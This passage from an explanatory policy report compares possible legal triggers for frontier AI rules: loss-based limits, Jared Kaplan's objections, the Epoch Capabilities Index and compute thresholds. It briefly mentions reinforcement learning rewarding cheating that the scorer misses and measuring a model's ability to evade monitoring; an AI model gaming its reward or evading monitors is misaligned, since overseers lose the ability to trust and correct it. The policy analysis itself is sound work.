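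The time a limit would allow depends on the rate of progress. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI's models until early 2026, the models would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current level. At the faster rate since then, they would take about four months.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. He had co-written the 2020 scaling-law paper that linked loss to compute, and he called loss an excellent research tool. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

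His first objection is that loss omits gains from reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists more of his examples, with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

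A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. These results are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone.

The second objection is that developers can change the number by arranging training or formatting the test differently. A company trying to stay under a limit would need its model to look worse, which is usually easier than making it look better. For example, it could train the model on less code, so that it scores badly on a test made of code while improving at biology.

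Even honest companies can get different numbers, because models divide text into different tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one divides the passage into 20 tokens, its average loss is 1.0 and its perplexity is 2.7. If the other divides it into 25 tokens, the figures are 0.8 and 2.2. A regulator could solve that problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Differences in the test text would be harder to fix, because each laboratory tests on its own private code. Kaplan therefore thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels.

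That suggests a different kind of rule, one that limits how much a company's loss can fall each year. A limit of 0.05 a year would have allowed OpenAI's progress from 2022 to early 2026 and restricted what followed. Such a rule would fit the SAFE AI Act's language about rates of growth, but officials would still need access to the code and the model to check the figures. According to The Rupture Brief, neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, names an outside verifier.

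Kaplan's third objection is that rules limiting only pre-training would lead laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous because it can reward cheating that the scorer misses. Lorica adds that companies could spend a pause looking for better training methods, then advance quickly once it ended.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than a debate over one number suggests, because Pachocki had already asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan wants several measures, covering a model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI accelerates AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of that research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans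 to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These measures relate more directly to the fear of losing control than a FLOP count does, but a court would find them much harder to apply.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another candidate, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fits them so that the following formula comes as close as possible to the scores that models actually achieved:

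expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above that level should score about 73 percent, and one 20 points above it about 88 percent. Because the fit links every benchmark to the others, Epoch AI can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

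In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a rule covering every model within 14 points of the record would have applied to models less than roughly a year behind the frontier. It would have included efficient models that a compute threshold misses, and it would have taken improvements from reinforcement learning into account.

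The index could support some legal decisions well. In Europe, a provider could cite a low score as evidence that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission could consider a high score when deciding whether to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, the Commerce Department could compare scores with compute figures before adjusting a threshold.

It works less well as the only trigger for a duty, because it shares the weaknesses of other capability tests. It also averages across subjects, so a specialised model could be very good at designing pathogens and still score poorly. Lorica notes that many benchmarks have become obsolete while loss has remained informative. Epoch AI has to add harder tests as models master the old ones, and each new fit can change the scores of existing models.

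A company could then gain or lose a legal duty without changing its model. A federal rule that adopts an outside standard normally adopts one fixed edition, which can limit this problem. But a fixed edition of the index would soon consist largely of tests that every leading model passes. An agency would have to approve new editions regularly and decide what happens to models whose scores crossed the threshold as a result.

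### Compute as a shield for small models

Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, disagreed about whether lawmakers should have used training compute at all. Achiam thinks it was the wrong standard from the start. Shavit defended it because it shields small models from regulation.

The evidence since 2024 mostly supports Achiam if the purpose of a threshold is to identify every dangerous model, because the 10^26 threshold gave no reason to examine DeepSeek-V3, o3 or many of the Claude models. But the other measures help the people Shavit had in mind less. Before spending anything, a university group can work out that a compute-based law does not apply to it. Under a rule based on perplexity or a capability index, the group might have to test its model to prove it was exempt, and could not be sure of the result in advance.

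Lawmakers could keep that protection with a threshold much lower than 10^26 FLOP. They could exempt models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP and use capability tests to decide which of the others need strict rules. Under that system, V3 would have been eligible for testing, while a group training a model with 10^22 FLOP could have ignored the law. Lawmakers would still have to treat biological models separately, because training xTrimoPGLM-100B took only 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The force of Sacks's concern about costs would then depend mainly on how expensive the tests were and who paid for them.
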